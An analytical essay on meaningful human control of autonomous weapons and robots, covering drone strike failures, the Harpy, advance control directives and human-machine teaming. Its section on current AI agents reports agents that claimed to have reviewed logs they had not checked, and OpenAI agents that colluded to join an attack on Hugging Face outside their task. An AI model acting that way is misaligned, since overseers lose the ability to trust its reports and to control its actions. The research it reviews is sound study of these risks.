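The best public evidence comes from the Reaper's smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator crew had watched the vehicles for more than three hours. The people inside were civilians. Village elders counted 23 dead, and US investigators 15 or 16. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses transcripts of the crew's conversation, the only public record of an armed drone crew talking during a live operation.

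The team's crew was in Nevada and its image analysts were in Florida. In Afghanistan, a controller who coordinated air support stood beside the ground commander, who would authorise the strike. Early on, the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle. The crew disputed this, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* describes the pilot relaying the analysts' observations to the ground unit. The pilot's message mentioned "two possible children", but the pilot had added the word "possible".

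Two hours later the pilot again reported two possible children. The controller asked whether they were toddlers or teenagers, and within two minutes everyone had settled on "adolescents", though nobody had seen anything new. The controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The official investigation blamed much of this on poor reporting. Its summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), concluded that the crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also found that command posts had failed to analyse the situation, and that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going. The vehicles had been driving away from the US troops for almost three hours.

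In Holder's alternative explanation, the team did share a picture of the situation, but it was wrong, and better relaying might not have corrected it. The controller had called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator arrived, and from then on the team worked to establish that a strike would satisfy the rules of engagement. When the crew could not see weapons, they inferred that the passengers were hiding them. When the controller heard about the children, the response was to reclassify them. Holder acknowledges that one case cannot show how common this problem is.

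A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 failed in a different way. Forces tracked a car for about eight hours and mistook it for a threat to the airport. The strike killed three men and seven children, none of whom was a threat. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child, but nobody noticed at the time. In Uruzgan, by contrast, part of the team saw the children, but their report was weakened as it was passed on.

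The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the mistaken strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and recommended better sharing of situation awareness. According to the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), the investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought better communication might have raised more doubts but would not necessarily have prevented the strike. He also proposed placing someone with the strike team to question its conclusions. This seems a better remedy for a team like the one in Uruzgan, where faster communication could have spread the mistaken belief as easily as the doubts.

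### The moral crumple zone

When real-time control fails, the nearest operator is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The driver in the TNO chapter's example, who suddenly has to take over from an autonomous car, is in this position.

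Elish does not claim that the operators in such cases do nothing wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But no instrument showed them the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. News reports focused on human error.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 also shows how a crew can lose its shared understanding of the situation within minutes. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. One pushed the nose down while the other pulled it up, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings, and it came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The pilots in theory had the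 time and knowledge to recover, but the aircraft's design made it harder for them to do so.

The same could happen to the operator with three drones. After a wrong decision, the record would show that a qualified person had looked at the scene and answered, but it might not show that someone else had assigned the third drone, which left the operator 30 seconds to make a judgement that takes 40.

The two strikes fit the concept less well. The Uruzgan crew had hours to act, and the analysts had told them about the children. Blame also went beyond the crew, since the US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded senior officers at battalion and brigade level. After the Kabul strike, Said found no misconduct or negligence and recommended no discipline, though commanders could still impose it. Teams thus also carry the opposite risk to the crumple zone, the problem of many hands, which affects TDP7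 too.

Several design conditions follow from these cases. The armed force should set the number of machines per operator by how long a proper decision takes, not by how many a person can keep in the air. Displays should show critical facts directly, and team members should be able to see one another's actions. Before a handover, the operator needs enough warning to understand the scene. If designers cannot provide that warning, they should not rely on a handover. Elish reports that Google reached this conclusion about its self-driving cars and abandoned the design in which the driver takes over only in the hardest situations.

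Testing has to cover the person and the machine together. Under the aviation rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so a failure in the interaction between them looks like the pilot's failure.

The machine also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. In the system by Xu and colleagues, the operator steers one drone at a time, and the others can hold their position or fly home if they meet a critical problem. Whether an action is safe depends on the moral question, since a drone that holds its position over a family's courtyard keeps filming them. According to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022), a Reaper that loses its link flies to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control. Until then, people control it only through decisions they made before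 the link failed.

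## How can people control a machine they can no longer reach?

People can control a machine they can no longer reach only through what they told it beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe two control patterns for this. In P3, the human gives precise instructions, as in TDP6, while in P4 the human gives a goal and lets the machine choose its actions.

### Precise instructions (P3)

In P3, a person decides how the machine should deal with each morally sensitive situation, writes these decisions into the plan and launches the machine. Hours or days may pass before the machine acts on the plan. The person gets no feedback during the mission, so a mistake in the plan goes uncorrected until the mission ends.

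The person in P3 needs anticipatory awareness, rather than the situation awareness that the operator needs in P1. Anticipatory awareness is the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations that the machine may face after launch, including both its surroundings and how it will behave in them.

Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that situation awareness only extends current events into the near future. An operator who sees a truck driving towards a bridge can tell that it will be there in a minute. Anticipatory awareness requires imagining things that nothing on the screen suggests. For example, someone planning Thursday's flight on Tuesday has to consider that a square that is empty now will hold a market on Thursday.

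Control through advance planning can fail, as when a drone flying over a village meets a funeral procession. The operator planned the drone's route around the sacred buildings from a mental picture of the village. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that the operator has meaningful control if that picture matches what the drone meets. The procession makes the picture wrong, even though the drone follows the plan exactly.

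Under this test, two operators could prepare the same flight with the same care, and only the one whose village held no funeral that day would have been in control. A careless operator could also pass if nothing unexpected happened. It seems fairer to judge the preparation. The TNO chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues comes closer to this by considering whether people who exercise prior control can predict the moral context accurately enough. An armed force could try to assess this before launch, for example by asking the operator which events would make the plan unacceptable and how likely they are.

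A planner can cover some unforeseen events with a general instruction. Telling the drone to climb whenever more than ten people are walking together would cover the funeral, and also a wedding that nobody thought of. The drone would sometimes climb unnecessarily and miss part of its inspection. Such an instruction also works only if the planner can describe a broad class of sensitive events by signs the drone can detect, and some events have no such signs.

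### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, is the main example of P3 in use. Before launch, the user enters the signal characteristics of a type of radar. The weapon then searches for up to two hours and attacks without further contact with its user. If the user learns ten minutes after launch that a family has taken shelter beside the radar, the user can no longer stop the attack.

The user may not even know where the attack will take place. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that operators can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. This is useful against an enemy who moves radars around, but the user has to foresee the situation around every place in the search area where such a radar might be. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, so it would respond in much the same way to a radar truck in an empty desert and one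 parked against a hospital wall. The user therefore has to judge proportionality for all of these places before launch.

The time limit matters because each additional hour gives the situation another chance to change. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an unforeseen moral event has a 5 percent chance of happening in any one hour. The chance that two hours pass without one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so the risk is about 10 percent. Over eight hours the risk rises to about 34 percent. The setting matters because it changes the hourly chance:

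| Chance of an unforeseen moral event in one hour | Risk over two hours | Risk over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (open desert) | 2 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 percent (scattered farms) | 10 percent | 34 percent |
| 20 percent (city) | 36 percent | 83 percent |

On these numbers, eight hours over the desert are safer than two hours over the farms. A time limit is therefore a poor guide to control unless we also know where the weapon is. The calculation probably underestimates the risk of long flights because it treats every hour alike. In practice, the user's information gets older, so a surprise is more likely in the eighth hour than in the first.

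The two-hour limit in the account by van Diggelen and colleagues fits newer versions of the Harpy less well. Ynetnews reported that the new model can fly for about nine hours, 40 percent longer than its predecessor, at an average of 120 kilometres per hour. In that time it could cover more than 1,000 kilometres. Palladyne AI, an American company, also describes missions of up to nine hours. It will manufacture the weapon and market it to the US military, according to Singsit (2026), in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*. Some of the nine hours may be spent flying to the search area, so the figure is not strictly comparable with two hours of searching. At 5 percent an hour, though, nine hours would bring the risk to 37 percent.

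The manufacturer IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), lists extended loitering among the weapon's highlights. Customers evidently want endurance, but longer endurance makes prior control harder. An armed force could still limit the search to less time than the fuel allows, if the weapon lets the user set a limit.

IAI also sells the Harop, a related weapon that carries a camera and keeps a human in the loop, which makes it an alternative for places that are hard to predict. The newer Harpy uses the Harop's airframe, so the airframe does not require prior control. A buyer who expects a working radio link can choose the Harop.

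### Goals (P4)

Precise instructions are of little use when the right action depends on circumstances that become clear only during the mission. The operator may also lack the time to write them. In P4, the operator therefore specifies a goal, and the machine plans how to reach it.

To control a machine they can no longer reach, people need system understanding as well as anticipatory awareness. System understanding means knowing how a machine turns its goals into actions well enough to predict its behaviour. It covers how the machine generally behaves, whereas situation awareness covers only the present moment. An operator could see exactly where a drone is and what it is filming without knowing what it will do if a crowd appears.

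Van Diggelen and colleagues compare P4 to a car navigation system, where the driver enters a destination and the system chooses the route. An unfamiliar turn does not alarm the driver, who knows that the roads lead to the destination and that the system respects basic traffic rules. The driver does not need to know anything about the algorithm. Likewise, a military operator needs to understand a machine's behaviour and limits, but need not be an AI expert.

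Although P4 is meant for unpredictable places, it still requires the operator to anticipate what will happen there. The navigation example suggests that this foresight can be less detailed, provided that the operator knows how the machine will fill in the details. The driver has to foresee that a road might be closed and that the system will then look for another, but not which road will be closed.

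How hard it is to control a machine that is out of reach depends on its type of AI. The TNO chapter uses a NATO classification with three types. Software that follows preprogrammed rules typically does the same thing in the same circumstances, so an operator can learn what to expect. People can influence a system that learns from data by choosing its training examples, which the chapter counts as a form of prior control, but the system will later face cases those examples didn't include. Adaptive systems that build models of their social surroundings are the hardest to predict, but they also cope best with an open and uncertain world, where an operator would most want to give a goal instead of a plan.

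### The face-recognising drone

To show where P4 fails, van Diggelen and colleagues use a fictional weapon from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 arms-control campaign video. In the video, swarms of cheap microdrones carry explosives and face-recognition software. Someone uploads pictures of political opponents, and the drones find and kill them.

This drone resembles the Harpy in that both weapons receive a description of the target, search for a match and destroy themselves in the attack. But Van Diggelen and colleagues class the Harpy's radar signature as a detailed instruction and the drone's picture of a face as a looser goal. The operator would have to know whether the drone attacks when bystanders surround the target, how it distinguishes people who look alike, and what it does when a face is partly hidden. They think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so they judge the drone insufficiently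 controllable and unethical.

They also consider the defence that an operator could trust the manufacturer and the certification agency to have built the drone in a morally correct way. They reject it because these organisations are far from the attack and do not know its circumstances, so if the operator cannot predict the attack either, nobody has made the moral decision.

The verdict is persuasive for the drone in the video, but the distinction between a signature and a face is less sharp than it seems. Both are patterns that a sensor compares with what it detects, and van Diggelen and colleagues themselves place actions and goals on a continuum. The two weapons differ partly in how reliably their sensors work, which engineers could measure and improve. They would still differ if recognition were perfect, because military radars are mostly in military places, while a person with a given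 face can be in a school, in a hospital bed or in the middle of surrendering. Someone could add a rule that forbids attacks near bystanders, but the operator would then also have to understand how the drone applies that rule.

Van Diggelen and colleagues mention goals vaguer than targeting a particular face, such as targeting all hostiles or winning the battle. They think P4 could not keep systems with such goals under control.

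A test in Sweden in January 2026 used goal-based control with real explosives. The drone chose its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). A Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), adds that the drone found several objects on the test range, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped its charge. People had defined the mission and its limits, and a pilot with a working link stood by but did not step in.

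"The most valuable target" is a goal, so the operator would need to know how the software assigns value, for instance whether it would rank a fire engine above a parked tank. This hardly mattered on a closed range. The test shows that a small drone can select a target on board, but not that its users could have predicted its choice in a busier place.

### Limiting where the machine may act

Where foresight is too hard, people can keep the machine out. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, for which engineers have designed its automation. Outside that domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, extended this to a moral operational design domain, in which designers specify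 what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can injure a person, but that is outside its morally acceptable use.

The TNO chapter applies the concept to weapons, defining the domain as the conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way. Its example is the Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales that shoots down missiles. The gun can fire autonomously, but its users allow this only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. In those conditions, the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

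Each of these limits removes the need for a moral judgement that the gun could not make. Speed was a poor sign of an attacker at the gate of the military base, but over the open sea hardly anything except a missile approaches a ship at such high speed. The domain excludes harbours, where there are ferries and houses behind the target. The navy sets this limit in its orders, so an inspector could not find it by taking the gun apart.

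The chapter recommends similar restrictions for other weapons, such as allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but banning them from cities. It recommends these restrictions over a general ban because a ban could force soldiers into the line of fire where a robot might have gone safely. But some systems may be so harmful and unpredictable that no setting makes their use acceptable, in which case the restriction amounts to a ban.

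A machine is harder to keep inside its domain when people cannot reach it. The Goalkeeper's crew are on board and can switch the gun's modes as the ship nears the coast. A drone without a link can stay within a boundary on a map, but its users cannot redraw that boundary if refugees cross it. They have to be confident that the area will remain acceptable for the whole flight, or give the drone a way to detect that it no longer is. Limiting the drone to a domain reduces what people have to anticipate, but they still need anticipatory awareness.

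### Advance control directives

There are two arguments for a stronger claim, that prior control can be enough even for weapons. The first, in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), is based on advance care directives in medicine. Patients have used these since the 1970s to refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. Devitt proposes that a commander should similarly sign an advance control directive, which governs what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

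To be responsible for a decision, the argument goes, a commander must be free to make it, know the circumstances and be able to act on it. Someone with two seconds to react to a cyberattack, or someone who has watched an empty stretch of ocean for days, meets none of these requirements very well. People cannot speed up careful reasoning much, but they can do it earlier. On this view, a decision made the week before may be more truly the commander's own than one rushed at the critical moment. Devitt adds that people can feel responsible for things they set in motion long ago, as a gardener does at harvest time.

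The signature comes after a long period of planning in simulation, which runs at a speed that suits people. Planners would slow down a cyber defence system to examine each of its decisions, and speed up an undersea surveillance mission to avoid long waits between events. They would run a swarm through many scenarios and study the range of results. The commander would plan with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience.

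Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive. It would describe the system, including its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, and the types of mission it may carry out. It would state the legal framework and the commander's own goals, values and appetite for risk. It would also say who is responsible for which behaviour, separating the manufacturer's responsibility from the commander's. The remaining items are safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records for later review. Commanders higher up would have to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility, but would not need to know every detail.

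The most awkward objection, which Devitt raises, also comes from the medical precedent. A lot of evidence indicates that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness is unpredictable, and patients and doctors rarely manage to discuss every turn it might take. War is no easier to predict. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine will not depart from what they authorised.

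This reply is only partly reassuring. A doctor who sees that a directive plainly does not fit the case can stop and ask what the patient would have wanted, whereas a machine that never deviates will follow the directive even in a situation that the people who wrote it did not imagine. The same problem arises in Devitt's own example, the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British forces to disaster and commanders had to be able to depart from it.

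Deception is another difficulty. A sensor may report an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has put up cardboard wheels. The directive can require high confidence, but confidence measures how well the image fits the software's model, and the enemy built the decoy to fit that model. Devitt suggests combining different sensors, but concedes that a clever opponent might fool several at once. The system may also behave in ways that nobody predicted, and then the directive cannot explain what it did.

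When people write rules about what a machine may do, they can easily overlook what it might fail to do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel on a secret mission that passes a stranded boat with civilians on board. Helping them could reveal its position. Unless somebody anticipated this situation, the vessel will sail on, and the commander is responsible for that as well.

The comparison also fails because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas the people under a drone have not agreed to any. Devitt acknowledges that commanders do not face the same danger as patients, but argues that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take the document seriously, but they do not give it the authority of a patient's consent.

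Devitt claims only that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that sets out the justification for others to examine. The directive does not make the use justified. Directives seem most promising for the less controversial cases on Devitt's list, such as robots that search for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship.

### Extending or replacing the user's will

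In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) makes the second, more ambitious argument that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can observe or stop it. Wood borrows a distinction between the firing loop, in which the weapon carries out rules, and the policy loop, in which people set them. For Wood, meaningful control requires people in the policy loop. Wood objects that requiring a human in each individual attack, as Article 36 demanded, would be a disguised ban on autonomous weapons and would also forbid many missile defences that hardly anyone opposes.

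Wood's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can deal with this in several ways:

- They can limit the hardware. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.
- They can limit the operation, for instance by keeping the weapon away from construction sites or launching it at night, when farmers are not on their tractors.
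- They can set the targeting parameters, such as requiring several sensors to agree, raising the confidence the software needs, or adding markings that it must never attack.

Each limit on a weapon removes possible outcomes, until those that remain are close to what the user wants. Wood calls such a weapon will-extending. If an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do this, each hit follows from the officer's decision. A will-offloading system does the opposite and leads people to hand over their judgement. Wood's typical example is a decision-support system that recommends targets for a human to approve. Because the human sees the recommendation first, it shapes what they think. A person in the loop may therefore have less control than someone who launched a weapon an hour ago.

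Under the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and they doubt that autonomous weapons can. Wood responds with the example of an office thermostat that lets the room get too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood argues that its owner still controls it and has simply forgotten an obligation. Similarly, Wood says, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls it and uses it criminally.

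The two sides partly mean different things by control. For Wood, it means that the weapon does what its user set it to do, while for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven it means that the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to the right reasons. An officer who keeps the tank hunter away from a construction site makes that arrangement more responsive, even though the weapon still cannot recognise a bulldozer. Careful use of Wood's limits might therefore help meet the tracking condition. The two sides still disagree about cases where something changes after launch. If a convoy of bulldozers drives into the grid square, Wood would say that the officer took a known risk and kept control, but the tracking condition fails because nothing in the arrangement can respond any more.

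The drawback of Wood's version is that if the blind shooter is in control, then human control is little evidence that the use of a weapon is acceptable, and that judgement has to rest mostly on the rules of distinction and proportionality. Wood largely accepts this and treats control as a minimum requirement. Readers who share Article 36's worry that almost any weapon is under human control in some minimal sense will find this requirement too weak.

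The argument also depends on conditions that are hard to guarantee. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Users must also be competent enough to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do, which amounts to requiring anticipatory awareness and system understanding. It is unclear how this fits with Wood's claim that an unpredictable weapon may still be under control but break the rule of distinction. If control does require foresight, a user who cannot foresee the face-recognising drone's behaviour does not control it, and Wood agrees with van Diggelen and colleagues.

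The same system can also carry out one person's decisions and replace another's. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, decision-support systems can improve human judgement, but considers them different in kind from autonomous weapons, whose users have to think through the whole engagement before launch. Users should do this, but nothing forces them to. An officer in a hurry could be in the policy loop and still decide almost nothing, by loading the manufacturer's default settings, accepting a grid square that a decision-support system proposed, and pressing the button.

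## How is a control pattern chosen, and can the machine be a team member?

In P3 and P4, the human's part ends at launch. As missions become more complex, the operator has to foresee more situations and predict how the machine will react to each. Van Diggelen and colleagues think nobody can do this beyond some level of complexity. In their fifth control pattern, P5, people and machines keep working together after launch, but nobody has to steer or watch the machine all the time.

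### Human-machine teaming (P5)

In P5, a human and a machine carry out a joint activity whose parts depend on one another. They coordinate when they need to and otherwise work without communicating. The human controls this joint activity, rather than the machine's separate actions (as in P1) or its goal (as in P4).

Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate P5 with two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots searching a house. The soldiers stay at the rear while the robots scout tight and dangerous spaces ahead. One robot detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. The other uses thermal imaging to find an insurgent hiding in a closet and guides the soldiers to make the arrest.

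The soldiers decide whether to investigate and whom to arrest, but they depend on the robots to decide what deserves an alert, as in TDP10. In the second discovery, the thermal camera shows a warm body in a closet, but it cannot show whether that person is an insurgent or a frightened child. If the robot reports an insurgent instead of a person, it influences how the soldiers open the door.

The human in P5 has to stay ready to step in. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect this to be much less work than real-time control, so one person could manage several machines. They admit that people who want machines to replace soldiers may see the need for a ready human as a drawback. Staying ready is also hard, as it is for the operator who monitors a drone in TDP5.

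### Justified team trust

An operator in P1 can check the machine at every step, but in P5 the human has to assume that nothing needs attention when the machine is silent. That assumption requires justified team trust, the confidence that the human and the machine will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. This trust grows gradually, as each experience of working together affects how much the human relies on the machine next time.

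The word "justified" matters because experience can lead to misplaced trust. A soldier who has seen a robot search fifty empty houses without a mistake may trust it in a house where a family is at home, but those searches are little evidence of how it will behave there.

Armies already have routines for building trust between people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their part, including how they will manage risks. The commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts. Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings. In the confusion, an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit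 by mistake.

A machine could give a kind of back briefing by showing in simulation what it would do in the house. A verbal explanation alone would be weaker evidence, because software that writes fluent text can restate an order correctly and still act differently.

Trust can also change during a mission. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes measuring and managing it while the mission is under way. Much research examines how to repair trust after a robot makes an obvious mistake, but dangerous surroundings can strain trust even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

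### Soldiers and robot dogs in virtual reality

The eight soldiers in TNO's virtual-reality trial got an early impression of working in such a team. The Dutch Ministry of Defence wanted to explore control over medium-sized robots at a very early stage of development, according to the TNO chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues. The robot resembled Boston Dynamics' Spot and had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, but no weapons. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. It would not need continuous supervision but would handle surprises less well than a person.

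The mission took place in a fictional country, Maresland, where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. Nobody knew whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team had to find and rescue victims, while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers and tried to prevent a second attack. Each team had three soldiers and five robots. In the scenario, robots worked within and beyond the soldiers' sight, searched a house, helped decide which victims to treat first, and lost their network connection. The researchers left out artificial morality so that the moral problems would become apparent.

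A week after the trial, the participants returned for a values workshop. They went through the mission step by step and named the values at stake, which the researchers arranged in three layers. The first layer concerned the mission and included justice, peace and the safety of citizens and troops. The second concerned the robot, which had to be effective, accurate and transparent. The third concerned working with the robot, where participants emphasised trust, training and responsibility.

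Some of these values conflicted. Searching quickly could save victims but risk mistakes that a careful search could avoid, and one participant would always put care first. The safety of citizens also conflicted with that of the troops, and another participant said that soldiers who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves might as well have stayed at home. The researchers concluded that such choices should remain under meaningful human control. Participants also wanted people to keep responsibility for triage, partly because a robot looking from a height of 70 centimetres could miss things that a standing person would see.

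They expected trust to develop slowly and be easily lost, citing a saying that trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback". They also thought that soldiers and robots would need to train together, and would learn some things only on the job.

Besides the complaints about approval requests and robots out of sight, some participants said they could not be sure that a robot in front of them was not the enemy's. From the trial and the workshop, van Diggelen and colleagues drew several requirements for the next design:

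- Limit the communication load, for instance by making more decisions before the mission.
- Help soldiers keep track of where each robot is and what it is doing.
- Keep robots near people, because an unarmed robot cannot arrest anyone and its appearance warns the enemy that troops are close.
- Do not use the robots on missions that require silence, unless they can move quietly enough.
- Prepare instructions for likely changes of plan, and let the robot determine when to carry them out.

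The third requirement complicates the house-search example, where the robots scout ahead, because a robot that finds a man in a closet may also alert him before the soldiers arrive.

The trial helped identify what a design should include, but it had no comparison group and did not show that any particular design kept soldiers in control. The workshop's values came only from military participants, although the chapter recommends involving ethicists and representatives of civilians. Civilians whose houses were being searched might have ranked privacy differently than the soldiers did.

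### How well do current AI agents work in teams?

In 2024, van Diggelen and colleagues thought that meaningful human control through P5 was not yet feasible. They thought a machine would need teaming intelligence, which includes understanding what its teammates know and expect, communicating appropriately and managing tasks that depend on one another. At the time, the best systems showed only elementary forms of it. AI agents have since become much more capable, and researchers have begun to test them as teammates.

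Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on 240 tasks. In each task, the model worked in a small team with other language models and a scripted teammate who created a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork.

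The leading models passed at least 93 percent of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. They took the initiative in only 73 percent of the tests where they had to notice a need that nobody had pointed out. When a teammate with important information became upset and withdrew, they handled it well only 45 percent of the time. In a closer study of initiative, three models acted in 92 percent of runs on quiet workdays but in only 72 percent on busy ones.

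For P5, this result is mixed. Soldiers would have good reason to expect such a machine to object to a dangerous shortcut, but less reason to assume that all is well when it is silent. The busy days are worrying because that is when a military team most needs alerts.

A machine that earns trust in a small team may not deserve it in a larger one. In one test, a model had to review its teammates' work logs, one of which contained hidden misconduct. Some models checked only some of the logs, missed the misconduct, and still made claims about all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never did this with four teammates, but did it in 74 percent of runs with sixteen. Two OpenAI models checked every log even with sixteen teammates. Similarly, a robot that summarises many other robots' reports could declare a building clear after checking the results for only a few rooms.

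Cooperation can be a problem. Wu and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, even though they had recognised that this was outside their task. The evaluation group METR attributed their participation partly to a tendency to help their peers. Justified team trust therefore requires confidence that a machine will sometimes refuse to help its teammates.

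Machine agents also have trouble adapting to a partner. In *NestRL* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with simulated partners that did not adapt to it. Its success rate fell to 33 percent when partners adapted and had different abilities that it had to infer. Agents trained against adaptive partners reached 77 percent, so training seems to solve at least part of the problem. Soldiers also adapt to their partners, and their abilities change when they are tired or wounded.

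Tests against human behaviour are rarer. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) took recorded encounters between pedestrians and vehicles and replaced one person in each with a language model. The models were more cautious than people about going first, yet had a higher estimated probability of collision. The recorded person could not react to the model, so live encounters might go better. Still, the result suggests that a hesitant machine can be unsafe if its partner cannot tell what it will do.

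A team's organisation can matter as much as its members' ability. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource. In one setting, the agents divided a limited computing budget among researchers' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size tested. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the agents' success in booking urgent patients from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's rate. These results support the idea behind team design patterns, though all the team members were machines.

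The largest body of evidence on real users comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

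This looks a lot like P5. People approve fewer actions and intervene more selectively, and the machine asks questions when the work gets hard. But the data do not show whether the interruptions and questions came at the right moments. Mistakes in software are usually easier to undo than mistakes in a house search. In a separate sample of agents' actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible.

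Deciding when to ask is difficult even for an agent that knows it is uncertain. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes information an agent can find itself from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent might be able to find out whether a closet contains a person, but the soldiers should decide whether to force its door open.

When several machines put questions to the same person, the best time for one to ask also depends on the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that no ranking computed separately for each agent can be optimal, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 artificial cases, a method that took this into account reduced costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules. A robot might therefore have to hold back a minor question because another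 robot has found a wounded civilian.

The 2024 verdict needs updating, since AI agents now ask useful questions, share information and refuse many bad requests. P5 already seems workable for tasks where mistakes are reversible and people can check the results. Much less evidence supports using it in a house search, where silence from the machine may mean it has missed someone and its human partners are under stress. An armed force would have to test the specific machine with the people who will use it, in teams of the intended size and on busy days.

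### Twenty-seven possible combinations

Van Diggelen and colleagues place their five patterns in a wider scheme with three dimensions, each with three options:

- People can control a machine's actions, its goals or a joint activity.
- They can exercise control in advance, in real time or, as in P5, when the team needs to coordinate.
- The controller can be one human, several humans or humans and machines together.

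This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The five patterns leave out some of these, such as lane assistance in a car, where the driver and the car steer together in real time. Another is a control station where one person directs a ship in real time by setting waypoints, which are goals rather than detailed steering commands.

A recent US test seems to belong in the same category as the ship. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one YFQ-44A drone, whose software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force calls this teaming, but as described, one human set goals in real time, which requires less of the machine than P5 does.

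Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that their selection of five patterns may seem somewhat arbitrary. They chose them to represent the most important military systems in the debate. They consider all 27 combinations viable, but some are difficult to picture, such as a joint activity that one person controls entirely in advance. The options also lack sharp boundaries. Prior control, for example, might mean instructions given minutes or years before the action.

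Each of the five patterns makes different demands:

| Pattern | What people control, and when | Human requirements | Machine requirements | Task and environment requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: real-time | Actions, in real time, by one human | Situation awareness and time to decide | Follows instructions exactly and at once; gives the operator enough information | Reliable link; manageable speed and number of machines |
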